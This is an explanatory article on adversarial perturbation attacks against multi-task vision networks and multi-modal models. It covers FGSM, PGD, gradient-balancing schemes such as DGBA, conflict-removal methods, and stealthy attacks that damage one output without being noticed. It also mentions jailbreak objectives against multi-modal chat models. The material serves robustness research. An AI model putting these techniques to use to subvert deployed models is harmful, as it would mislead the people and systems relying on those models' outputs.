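# Adversarial attacks on multi-modal models, and whether gradient balancing from multi-task attacks works on them

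## Adversarial perturbations, multi-task models and multi-modal models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model make a mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, in which changes to a photograph's pixel values too small for a person to notice caused GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to label a panda as a "gibbon".

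Much of the research since then concerns models with one kind of input and one output. Newer multi-task models give several outputs for the same input, such as a depth map and object labels for one photograph. Multi-modal models, also newer, combine several kinds of input, such as a photograph and a written question about it. Researchers have built attacks that damage all the outputs of a multi-task model at once by balancing each task's influence on the perturbation. Whether the same balancing helps against multi-modal models depends on how both kinds of model work internally.

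### Choosing the change by gradient

Every trained network comes with a loss function L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. With x for the image, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation, the attacker's problem is:

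maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

The perturbation budget ε is the most that each pixel value can change. This limits the perturbation's max norm, or L∞, so the allowed images fill a box around x. Digital images usually store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so papers often give budgets in 255ths. A budget of 2/255 lets each value move by at most two levels. Other attacks use different limits, such as the L0 norm, which caps how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

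Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny shifts matter using a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Adding δ changes the output by w·δ. If the attacker sets each δᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, every term raises the output, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of entries. Larger images have more entries, so the same ε can change the output more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries, so at ε = 0.007, the value in the panda example, the output rises by roughly a thousand times m. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same method works on them because they are designed to be nearly linear so that they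 are easier to train.

For a network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, takes the place of the weights. It lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Computing the FGSM step takes one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) drove a simple classifier to 99.9% error and a stronger network to 89.4%. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave 87.15% error. These perturbations are large, since 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified using 0.25 on MNIST by noting that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read them easily. FGSM does not try to find the smallest harmful change. It was designed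 for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out.

### What the sign step throws away

The sign function in FGSM turns every positive gradient value into +1 and every negative one into −1, so a pixel whose gradient is 0.0003 moves as far as one whose gradient is 40. Multiplying the loss by a thousand multiplies every gradient value by a thousand but changes no signs, so the overall scale of the loss does not affect the perturbation.

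When the change to each pixel is capped, using only the sign of the gradient maximizes the rise in loss, at least to first order. The predicted rise is a sum with one term per pixel, and each term is largest when its pixel is at one end of its allowed interval. The sign of the gradient at that pixel determines which end.

The sign step erases the overall scale of a combined gradient, but the *relative* weights an attacker puts on several objectives still affect the perturbation. Suppose an attacker wants to raise two losses, A and B, and adds their gradients before taking the sign. At some pixel, A's gradient is +5 and B's is −0.1. The sum is +4.9, so the pixel goes up and B has no influence. Doubling both gradients changes nothing, but multiplying only B's by 100 makes the sum −5, and the pixel goes down. Gradient balancing for multi-task models adjusts these relative weights.

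### Repeating the step

A single step of size ε relies on the gradient at the starting image and treats it as valid across the whole box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the original x or from a random point nearby. The projection Π moves any image outside the allowed box to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel cap, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

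In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters. For individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box of allowed perturbations. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture based on two small image datasets, but PGD has become a standard attack.

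Cevher (2024), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, objects to the name "projected gradient descent" because the attacker increases the loss, and because practitioners usually repeat the FGSM step where a textbook projected method would follow the gradient itself. The second point matters here because the FGSM step uses only the gradient's sign and discards its scale, which a plain gradient step would keep.

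### Aims and access

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that the attacker raises the model's error and does not care which wrong answer results. A targeted attack drives the model towards a chosen output t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives formulas for both. To make the attack targeted, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it, so that the loss for t falls. For a model that writes text, t can be an entire sentence. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on multi-modal chat models, adds the jailbreak as a further objective, in which the attacker maximises the probability that the answer contains forbidden content.

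All of these formulas need ∇ₓL, which an attacker can compute only if they have the model itself. This is called a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and explains that assuming such a well-informed attacker tests a system against the worst case. If the model is hidden, the attacker has two main options. With query access, they can submit many slightly different inputs and use the outputs to estimate a useful direction for the perturbation. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this for classifiers. The other option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then uses it on the hidden model.

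Adversarial perturbations lose strength when transferred to another model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attacks, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that perturbations computed on an ordinary network caused 19.6% error on a version trained to resist attacks, while perturbations computed on the resistant version caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one.

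Of the 65 papers on multi-modal chat models that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume a black-box attacker (one who cannot look inside the model), 16 assume a white-box attacker (one who can), and the rest are in between or mixed. Images are the main point of entry, and 58 of the 65 papers involve image or video inputs.

### Several outputs, or several inputs

In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked multi-task vision networks trained on NYUv2, a set of photographs of indoor scenes. For each photograph, these networks predict the distance to each point (depth), the direction each surface faces (surface normals) and the kind of object each pixel belongs to (segmentation). The tasks can share most of their computation. Three separate networks needed 63.83 million parameters, while a single network with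 a fully shared trunk needed 21.28 million.

The losses are cross-entropy for segmentation, a measure of angle for the normals, and absolute error for depth. They have unrelated units, but they all depend on the same pixels, so their gradients with respect to those pixels have the same shape. An attacker can therefore add the gradients entry by entry to get one δ.

Multi-modal models vary more than multi-task models do. The table compares four kinds with the multi-task model and assumes a white-box attacker throughout. In the table, an encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding.

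| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Where an attacker can take gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task vision model | One image | Depth, surface normals, segmentation | From each task's loss to the same pixels |
| Two encoders with a shared space (CLIP) | An image and a text | Two embeddings and their similarity | From the image embedding or the similarity to the pixels |
| Fusion encoder (ALBEF, TCL) | An image and a text | One joint embedding, used to match or classify the pair | From the image embedding or the joint embedding to the pixels |
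| Chat model with a vision encoder | Images and a written prompt | Text | From the probability of an answer, or from the vision encoder's features, to the pixels |
| Robot policy | Camera images and an instruction | Movements of the robot | From an error in the predicted movement to the camera pixels |

CLIP places images and texts in one space, where a picture and its caption should lie close together, so a search engine can rank captions by their similarity to a picture. This ranking task has no class label y to use in the attack's loss. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, therefore attacked the embedding itself. They used ten PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 2/255 to maximise the divergence between the embeddings of the perturbed and original images. The gradient in this attack runs through the image encoder only. A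 word cannot be shifted by ε, so they attacked text by replacing at most one token (a word or piece of a word).

A fusion encoder adds a third network, which combines the two embeddings into a joint one. The attacker can then choose where to start the backward pass, which can substantially affect the success rate. Zhang, Yi and Sang perturbed only the image and attacked ALBEF's caption retrieval on the Flickr30K dataset. Targeting the image encoder's summary vector succeeded in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.5% for the joint encoder's summary vector. When they targeted the full set of vectors instead, the success rates were nearly equal, at 59.2% for the image encoder and 60.0% for the joint encoder. ALBEF uses the separate embeddings to shortlist candidates and the joint embedding to rank them, so an attacker can do damage at either stage.

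Chat models have a similar structure up to the last step. In Jain and colleagues' notation, each input Xᵢ has its own encoder and perturbation budget εᵢ. A fusion function merges the encoders' outputs, and a decoder turns the merged representation into text. An attacker can backpropagate from the output text through the whole model, or ignore the language part and distort the vision encoder's features directly. Attacking the encoder alone works because developers often reuse encoders pretrained on a single modality, and these keep their weaknesses. A perturbation made to fool an ordinary image classifier can also mislead the chat model's encoder.

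Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that output movements instead of text. The loss is therefore an error in position, rotation or grip, and a mistake at one moment changes what the camera shows at the next. The attacker's calculation for a single camera frame is otherwise much like that for a chat model.

### Where the question comes from

In *Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples in multi-task learning* (*Neurocomputing*, December 2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues present the dynamic gradient balancing attack, which weights each task's gradient by the inverse of that task's current loss and then adds the weighted gradients. In the conclusion, they suggest adapting the attack to large multi-modal models "such as GPT-4o or Gemini", which they call "a non-trivial challenge". They must have added this suggestion in a later revision, since GPT-4o did not exist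 when the first version appeared in 2023.

They say the method is difficult to apply to GPT-4o and Gemini because outsiders can only use these models through an interface that returns answers and no gradients. Without gradients there is nothing to balance, so the method would need what they describe as gradient-free strategies. A transfer attack might avoid this problem, but attacks usually become weaker when transferred.

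They do not discuss a second difficulty. Their method balances several losses that depend on one image, but a chat model that answers one question about one image has a single loss. An attacker can compute a gradient for each of the model's two inputs, but the pixel and text gradients have different shapes and separate budgets, so adding them makes no sense. The multi-task structure returns only if the attacker sets several goals for the same image, such as wrong answers to many different questions. NIST lists the robustness of multi-modal models as an open challenge, with some papers finding that extra modalities give a degree of protection and others finding that attacks on all of them at once succeed. Researchers can test whether balancing helps without first solving the problem of access, because anyone can compute the gradients of open models.

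## Balancing the gradients of several tasks by size

An attacker of a multi-task model has one gradient per task but only one image to change, so they need a rule for combining the gradients into a single step. Multi-task attacks differ mainly in this rule.

Zhang and colleagues sort the earlier attempts into two kinds. The Single attack follows one task's gradient and ignores the rest, so any damage to the other tasks is a side effect. On NYUv2, attacking segmentation or depth alone did little harm to the surface normals. The Total attack adds the gradients of all n tasks and then takes the sign:

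δ = ε · sign(∇L₁ + … + ∇Lₙ)

Since the losses have unrelated units, one task's gradient can outweigh the others at most pixels only because of its scale. On NYUv2, the damage from Total was similar to that from attacking segmentation alone, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that segmentation dominates the sum.

They also tried taking the sign of each gradient first and adding the signs afterwards, which they call SignTotal:

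δ = ε · sign(sign(∇L₁) + … + sign(∇Lₙ))

Every task now counts equally at every pixel, so none can dominate by having larger gradients. If there are only two tasks and they disagree, their signs cancel and the pixel doesn't change. With three, the pixel changes in the direction most of them share. But SignTotal throws away useful information, since a pixel that barely affects depth counts as much for depth as one that affects it strongly.

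### Dividing each gradient by its loss

The dynamic gradient balancing attack (DGBA) starts from a different measure of harm. Researchers in multi-task learning usually judge a model by how far each task's accuracy has moved, in per cent, from a baseline. Zhang and colleagues make this an attack objective by taking the unattacked model as the baseline and using each task's loss as a stand-in for its accuracy:

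maximise Σᵢ [Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x)] / Lᵢ(x) over δ, with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k

A loss that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 now counts as much as one that goes from 4 to 8. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so they replace each loss with its straight-line approximation around the clean image, Lᵢ(x + δ) ≈ Lᵢ(x) + δ · ∇Lᵢ(x). The clean losses in the numerator cancel, which leaves

δ · g, where g = Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(x) / Lᵢ(x)

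As with FGSM, the best step is δ = ε · sign(g). The paper formulates the problem as an integer linear programme, which it relaxes and then rounds, but its appendix confirms that the solution is this same step. In practice, DGBA is PGD, or another gradient attack, with each task's gradient divided by that task's loss.

The gradient of log L is ∇L / L, so g is the gradient of Σᵢ log Lᵢ, and DGBA is equivalent to attacking the sum of the logarithms of the losses. The units of each loss therefore don't matter. If the depth loss is in centimetres instead of metres, both the loss and its gradient grow a hundredfold and their quotient stays the same. DGBA needs only one backward pass through the summed logarithms to compute g, while SignTotal needs a separate pass for each task. The method is "dynamic" because the weights change during the attack. Once a task's loss has doubled, its gradient counts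 half as much.

Guo, Xu and colleagues had already used the logarithm in 2020, in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*. They trained a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, to raise the sum of the logs of the task losses. They found the log important for the attack's strength because it narrows the differences in scale that let one task dominate. Their generator has a shared encoder but a separate decoder for each task, so it makes a different perturbation for each one. DGBA applies much the same objective to a single perturbation that has to harm every task.

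Dividing each task's gradient by its loss puts the tasks in common units, but it does not make their gradients equally large. This is most likely to cause problems when a loss is close to zero. With an absolute error, as in depth estimation, the gradient does not shrink as the error does, so the quotient can become huge and that task can dominate the update. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the quotient stays moderate. The losses also have to be positive, because dividing by a negative loss would flip the sign of that task's gradient. Zhang and colleagues say their losses are cross-entropy, squared error or absolute error, which are never negative. Their loss for surface normals, "the inverse of cosine similarity", is not on that list and is safe only if they defined it so that it cannot be negative.

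They also argue that the linear approximation is almost exact. They measured 100 NYUv2 images and put the main neglected term at less than 0.38% of the linear term at ε = 8. The bound behind this figure allows for one curvature term per pixel value, but the quadratic term has one for every pair of pixel values, so the real error could be far larger. Their own results suggest that it is. If the losses were that close to linear, a single FGSM step would do about as well as PGD, but on the fully shared network, FGSM with DGBA's weights scores 39.40 on their damage measure and PGD with the same weights scores 88.51. The error does little harm to the attack, since PGD recomputes the gradients after every small step.

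### Stepping by one objective and choosing by another

The derivation divides by the losses on the clean image, but the published algorithm divides by the losses on the current image, so each step follows the gradient of Σᵢ log Lᵢ. The detailed version builds on APGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its step size and keeps the best image found so far. It selects the best image by comparing Σᵢ (Lᵢ − lᵢ) / lᵢ, where lᵢ is task i's loss on the clean image.

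These two objectives can rank images differently. Suppose two tasks both start with a loss of 1, and one candidate image gives losses of 3 and 3, while another gives 8 and 1. The sum of logs is higher for the first image, because log 9 is larger than log 8. The comparison with the clean losses favours the second, because its increases total 700%, against 400% for the first. So the steps move towards even damage, but the final image chosen can be one with uneven damage. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this difference, though it is relevant to some of their results.

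### A small example

Consider an image with three pixel values and two tasks. Task A has a loss of 4 and a gradient of (4, −2, 1). Task B has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.4).

Total adds the gradients to get (3.7, −1.8, 1.4), so it steps (+, −, +). DGBA first divides by the losses, which gives (1, −0.5, 0.25) for A and (−3, 2, 4) for B. The sum is (−2, 1.5, 4.25) and the step is (−, +, +). For SignTotal the signs cancel at the first two pixel values and agree at the third, so the step is (0, 0, +). With ε = 0.01 and linear losses, the effects are:

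| Attack | Step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | (+, −, +) | +0.07 (+1.75%) | −0.001 (−1%) |
| DGBA | (−, +, +) | −0.05 (−1.25%) | +0.009 (+9%) |
| SignTotal | (0, 0, +) | +0.01 (+0.25%) | +0.004 (+4%) |

Total makes the model slightly *better* at task B, and DGBA makes it better at task A. Total takes the same step as an attack on A alone, and DGBA takes the same step as an attack on B alone, so balancing has only changed which task dominates. DGBA still does best by its own measure, the sum of the relative changes, with +7.75% against +4.25% for SignTotal and +0.75% for Total.

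The two gradients conflict because their inner product, −1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = −1.2, is negative. Dividing the gradients by positive losses changes the size of the inner product but not its sign, so reweighting can keep one gradient from dominating the other but does not remove the conflict.

Even when the tasks conflict, a good choice of weights may still raise both losses. The step (+, +, +) raises A's loss by 0.75% and B's by 3%, and an attacker could produce it by giving B between 10 and 13.3 times A's weight. DGBA gives B 40 times A's weight because A's loss is 40 times B's, and it doesn't check whether a different ratio would harm both tasks. Repeating the step can help, because the ratio falls as B's loss grows and A's shrinks. If the losses kept changing at the same rates, the ratio would reach 13.3 after each pixel value had moved by about 0.16. The first pixel value would then start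 moving in the opposite direction, and both losses would rise. If the budget is smaller than that, the attack leaves task A with a lower loss than it had at the start.

### Weights that follow the damage

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) proposed another attack with changing weights, the weighted gradient attack (WGD). It was built to test a defence, tuning the tasks' weights during training, which seemed to make models much harder to attack. In one model that detected occlusion edges and estimated depth, PGD on both tasks raised the edge error by 18.5 times its clean value with equal weights, but by only 4.93 times with tuned ones. Under WGD the figures were 90.67 and 89.89, so tuning gave almost no protection.

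That result is only weak evidence that WGD's weights help, because Auto-PGD (the same algorithm as APGD), which has no rule for reweighting tasks, also broke the defence, with an increase of 78.65 times on the tuned model. For depth with other auxiliary tasks, Auto-PGD was mostly stronger than WGD.

WGD takes its weights from GradNorm, a method for balancing tasks during training. It divides each task's current loss by its starting loss, Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0), and then divides this ratio by the average ratio over all tasks. Losses fall during training, so a high ratio marks a task that is lagging behind and needs more weight. An attack aims to raise the losses, so there a high ratio marks a task that has already been harmed more than the others. Ghamizi and colleagues describe a task with a small ratio as "faster to perturb", but in an attack a small ratio means that the task's loss has risen more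 slowly.

Suppose A's loss has doubled and B's has not changed. The ratios are 2 and 1, their average is 1.5, and WGD gives A a weight of 1.33 and B a weight of 0.67. DGBA would instead halve A's weight. At the first step all of WGD's ratios equal 1, so WGD is identical to the Total attack. It then gives more weight to whichever task that step hurt most.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the same feedback. In their tests on NYUv2, DGBA did more damage on average than WGD at every perturbation budget and spread the damage more evenly over the three tasks.

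### DGBA against the simple attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on NYUv2 and on Tiny-Taskonomy, another set of indoor images, with five tasks (segmentation, surface normals, depth, keypoints and edges). They trained 25 networks on NYUv2 and 15 on Tiny-Taskonomy, all with the same basic design. The networks ranged from a separate one for each task to a single one whose whole trunk is shared by the tasks.

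They measure damage by average relative performance (ARP). For every metric of a task, they compute the percentage by which the attack made it worse. They average these percentages within each task and then across tasks, so a higher ARP means a stronger attack. The table gives some of the results for PGD at ε = 8 (8/255). They did not report SignTotal for Tiny-Taskonomy.

| Network | Best attack on one task | Total | SignTotal | DGBA |
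|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, separate networks | 62.14 (depth) | 50.52 | 67.85 | 73.41 |
| NYUv2, partly shared (42.54 million parameters) | 80.94 (depth) | 69.39 | 88.58 | 93.88 |
| NYUv2, fully shared | 105.74 (depth) | 58.79 | 83.56 | 88.51 |
| Tiny-Taskonomy, separate networks | 248.04 (segmentation) | 282.01 | – | 274.17 |
| Tiny-Taskonomy, partly shared (62.48 million parameters) | 216.15 (segmentation) | 252.55 | – | 261.82 |
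| Tiny-Taskonomy, fully shared | 231.23 (segmentation) | 231.08 | – | 196.07 |

The paper's main text shows eight networks per dataset. DGBA has the highest ARP on seven of them for NYUv2 and on six for Tiny-Taskonomy. In both datasets, other attacks have a higher ARP on the fully shared network. On NYUv2, attacking only depth, one of the three tasks, works better than DGBA on that network. On Tiny-Taskonomy, the plain sum beats DGBA by 35 points, and attacking only segmentation does very slightly better than the sum.

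The full NYUv2 results are less favourable to DGBA than the selection of eight. Zhang and colleagues count 80 first places for DGBA in 100 comparisons. Of these, 25 come from Auto-SAGA, an attack designed for several separate networks, where the only opponent was Auto-SAGA without the balancing. Another 24 come from single-step FGSM. DGBA comes first on 16 of the 25 networks with PGD and on 15 with APGD. All its losses are to attacks on depth alone, and they occur on just one of the ten networks with the most parameters but on all four with the fewest, where the tasks share most of their computation.

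The published PGD scores, averaged over all 25 networks, are 62.5 for Total, 85.5 for SignTotal, 87.9 for attacking depth alone and 92.4 for DGBA. Balancing clearly beats adding the raw gradients, but about three quarters of that gain comes from stopping the largest gradient from dominating, since SignTotal achieves it without weights. With the stronger APGD, SignTotal achieves less than half of the gain, but attacking depth alone comes within two points of DGBA (108.4 against 110.2).

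DGBA compares better with the other attacks at smaller budgets. At ε = 4 with PGD, it ranks first on 19 of the 25 networks. Zhang and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 16 and found that DGBA had the best average result across the networks at almost every setting, though Total sometimes matches it from about ε = 10 upwards. They saw a similar pattern on 20 networks built on MobileNetV2, a smaller design.

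They also tested whether fixed weights could work as well as DGBA. For each NYUv2 network, they searched over combinations of three weights between 0.1 and 0.9 that add up to 1. DGBA beat the best combination in 49 of 50 cases. But with PGD, the best weight for depth was 0.8 on 20 of the 25 networks, the highest value the grid allows when the other two tasks get at least 0.1 each. The best fixed weights may therefore lie outside the grid. On the fully shared network they do, because the best combination in the grid scored 75.88, while putting all the weight on depth scored 105.74.

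### What an average of percentages rewards

Attacking depth does so well partly because of how ARP is calculated. Segmentation on NYUv2 is measured by pixel accuracy and the overlap between predicted and true regions. Neither can fall by more than 100%, so an attack that destroys segmentation adds at most 33.3 points to the average over three tasks. Depth has five metrics, and two of them are errors with no upper limit. If both errors grow tenfold, an increase of 900% each, they add 120 points on their own, so an attacker who wants a high ARP should spend most of the budget on depth.

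On the fully shared network, attacking depth alone with APGD scores 133.54. Zhang and colleagues also report that this attack harms the other tasks, on average, 15% as much as it harms depth. If both figures come from the same run, the depth metrics got worse by about 308% and those of the other two tasks by about 46% on average. The attack is very uneven, and it has the highest score of any gradient attack they tried on that network.

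On Tiny-Taskonomy they scored each task by its loss, so segmentation was scored by cross-entropy, which has no upper bound. Attacking segmentation alone was the strongest single-task attack on all 15 networks, although it never was on NYUv2. The datasets also differ in other ways, but one would expect this change from the scoring. With five separate networks, attacking segmentation alone gives an ARP of 248.04. The other four networks share no parameters with the segmentation network, so almost all of this must come from segmentation, whose loss would have to rise by roughly 1,200%.

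This makes DGBA's weaker result on the fully shared network more puzzling, because DGBA aims to maximise the average relative increase in loss, which is what ARP measures on Tiny-Taskonomy. A likely reason is that its steps don't match its stated goal. When segmentation's loss reaches ten times its clean value, DGBA cuts the weight of segmentation's gradient to a tenth. ARP still measures every further increase relative to the small clean loss, so pushing segmentation's loss higher continues to raise ARP. Total never reduces segmentation's weight and ends up within 0.15 points of the attack on segmentation alone.

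An attack that damages all tasks evenly can thus have a lower ARP than one that damages a single task. Someone who wants to break every task would want to know the smallest per-task damage, or at least see the damage to each task side by side. Zhang and colleagues plot the damage to each task for some attacks, and those plots support their claim about balance more directly than the ARP tables do.

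Ghamizi and colleagues use a similar score with a more extreme form of the same problem. They compute the relative increase in error for each image and then average, so a few images with almost no error before the attack can dominate the average. Under their adaptive attacks, segmentation never scores above 1, while occlusion edges reach 377.8 in one case.

### Perturbations carried to other networks

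Zhang and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, using the fully shared NYUv2 network as the surrogate and seven other NYUv2 networks as targets. They tested each target with PGD, APGD and Auto-SAGA, and report that DGBA achieved the highest ARP in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

Their table supports this only if single-task attacks are excluded. DGBA beats Total, SignTotal and plain Auto-SAGA in 18 of 21 cases, and loses to a summed attack only on the three separate networks. But on two targets, attacking depth alone does better than DGBA with both PGD and APGD. With PGD, it scores 44.55 against DGBA's 41.52 on one target and 44.77 against 43.44 on the other. With these four losses included, DGBA comes first in 14 of the 21 cases.

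Some of the 14 wins are tiny. On one target, DGBA scores 27.21 with PGD and Total 27.06, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars to show whether such a gap could be noise. On the three separate networks, DGBA's score drops from 73.41 in the white-box attack to 25.14 in the transfer attack. The choice of method hardly matters in the transfer attack, where Total scores 25.57 and SignTotal 22.85.

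Attacking depth alone also loses much of its advantage on the target networks. It was 17 points stronger than DGBA on the surrogate, but it is the best PGD attack on only two of the seven targets, and on three targets it does less damage than attacking segmentation alone. Evidently, the strongest attack on the surrogate is often not the strongest on another network, even though all of these networks share a basic design and a training set.

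The table also contains a mistake. Its caption gives ε = 8, but the white-box row for the surrogate repeats the paper's ε = 4 results. For DGBA under PGD, the row has 69.60, while the ε = 8 table has 88.51. The transfer scores may still be for ε = 8, as the text says. If so, the loss of strength in transfer is larger than the table shows.

### Harming one task and sparing the others

An attacker might instead want to damage one output while the others keep working, to avoid a general failure that someone would notice. *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as maximising the target task's loss under the constraint that no other task's loss rises above its clean value.

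Solving this directly is hard, so they go back to a weighted sum of losses, with a positive weight for the target and negative weights for the tasks to protect. A step along the combined gradient then raises the target's loss while pushing the others down. If the negative weights are too small, the other tasks suffer; if they are too large, the attack spends its budget on improving those tasks. Their algorithm adjusts the weights after every PGD step:

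wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · [Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x)]

A protected task's weight becomes more negative when the task's loss is above its clean value, and rises again when the loss is below it. Each time the constraint holds, the algorithm also shrinks λᵢ, the size of the adjustment, to keep the weights from oscillating. Guo and colleagues say that adjusting the weights is guaranteed to reach an optimal solution that satisfies the constraints, but they give no proof. No such guarantee exists in general for losses as irregular as those of deep networks.

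The method still works well in their experiments. On NYUv2 with ε = 8/255, an ordinary PGD attack on depth raised the depth error from 40.57 to 240.52 and cut the segmentation score from 46.56 to 14.58. The stealthy attack raised the depth error almost as much, to 225.11, but the segmentation score rose from 46.56 to 52.83 and the error in the normals fell slightly. Segmentation can improve because the attacker uses the correct labels for every task, and so can nudge the image towards the right segmentation while pushing the depth map away from the truth.

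Although the tasks in these networks share a trunk, a small perturbation can move their losses in opposite directions. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the stealthy attack on disparity (a measure related to depth) even did more damage to its target than the ordinary attack, with an error of 1,008 compared with 825 at ε = 8/255. In principle, an attack with extra constraints cannot beat a fully optimised attack without them, so the ordinary attack must have stopped well short of the worst perturbation within its budget.

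## Objectives that pull in different directions

Balancing the tasks' gradients by size does not remove any conflict between them. People who train multi-task models face the same problem when they update the weights. Some methods change the direction of the combined gradient, and others give priority to whichever task is doing worst. Attackers can adapt these methods to increase the losses instead of reducing them.

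### Subtracting the opposing part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It compares the tasks' gradients two at a time. If gᵢ and gⱼ have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

where ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of gⱼ. This removes the part of gᵢ that works against task j. What remains is perpendicular to gⱼ and so, to first order, leaves task j's loss alone. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. PCGrad corrects each task's gradient against all the others in random order, then adds up the results. Researchers have since used this projection in attacks on vision-language models and robot policies.

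In the earlier three-pixel example, task A has the gradient (4, −2, 1) and task B has (−0.3, 0.2, 0.4), and their inner product is −1.2. PCGrad changes A's gradient to (2.76, −1.17, 2.66) and B's to (−0.07, 0.09, 0.46). The new gradients add up to (2.69, −1.09, 3.11), and a small step in that direction raises both losses.

The same holds for any two tasks whose gradients are not exactly opposite. B's corrected gradient is perpendicular to A's original gradient, so it has no effect on A's loss, while A's corrected gradient still points partly along A's original gradient. If the gradients are exactly opposite, both corrected gradients are zero and the attack stalls.

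That guarantee doesn't hold with three or more tasks, because correcting a gradient to remove a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. Its method, CAGrad, searches for the direction that most improves the worst-off task while staying within a set distance of the average gradient.

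For two tasks, PCGrad is another way to choose weights. The result above equals 1.06 times A's gradient plus 5.14 times B's, so B gets about 4.9 times A's weight. Conflict removal and gradient balancing differ here only in how they set that ratio.

### The shortest combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest:

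minimise ‖w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ‖² over w, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₘ = 1

If the shortest average, d, is not zero, then d · gᵢ ≥ ‖d‖² for every task, so a small step along d raises all the losses. The inequality holds because, if some gᵢ had an inner product with d smaller than ‖d‖², shifting a little weight to that task would make the average shorter. If d is zero, the point is Pareto stationary, and no small step can raise every loss at once. If all the weights are also positive there, a small step can raise one loss only by lowering another.

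In the example, MGDA gives A a weight of 0.063 and B a weight of 0.937. Both losses rise at the same rate along the resulting direction, (−0.03, 0.06, 0.44). B gets nearly all the weight because its gradient is much shorter than A's, and the shortest weighted average tends to lie near the shortest gradient.

### What the sign step does to these guarantees

Both guarantees apply to a small step along the combined gradient, but under a per-pixel budget, attackers usually use the gradient's sign instead. The table shows the effect of each choice in the example, with ε = 0.01 and linear losses. In the rows marked "direction kept", the attacker scales the combined gradient until its largest entry reaches ε.

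| Rule | Step, in multiples of ε | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad, direction kept | (0.86, −0.35, 1) | +0.052 (+1.3%) | +0.0007 (+0.7%) |
| PCGrad, sign | (1, −1, 1) | +0.07 (+1.75%) | −0.001 (−1%) |
| MGDA, direction kept | (−0.07, 0.14, 1) | +0.0045 (+0.1%) | +0.0045 (+4.5%) |
| MGDA, sign | (−1, 1, 1) | −0.05 (−1.25%) | +0.009 (+9%) |

After the sign function is applied, PCGrad takes the same step as the plain sum of the gradients, and MGDA takes the same step as DGBA. Each of these two steps lowers one of the losses. The only sign step that raises both losses is (+, +, +), which requires B to have between 10 and 13.3 times A's weight. PCGrad gives B too little weight, at 4.9 times A's, and MGDA gives it slightly too much, at 14.9 times.

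PCGrad's direction harms B slightly at the first two pixel values and makes up for it at the third. The sign step moves all three by the full ε, so the gain at the third no longer makes up for the harm at the first two.

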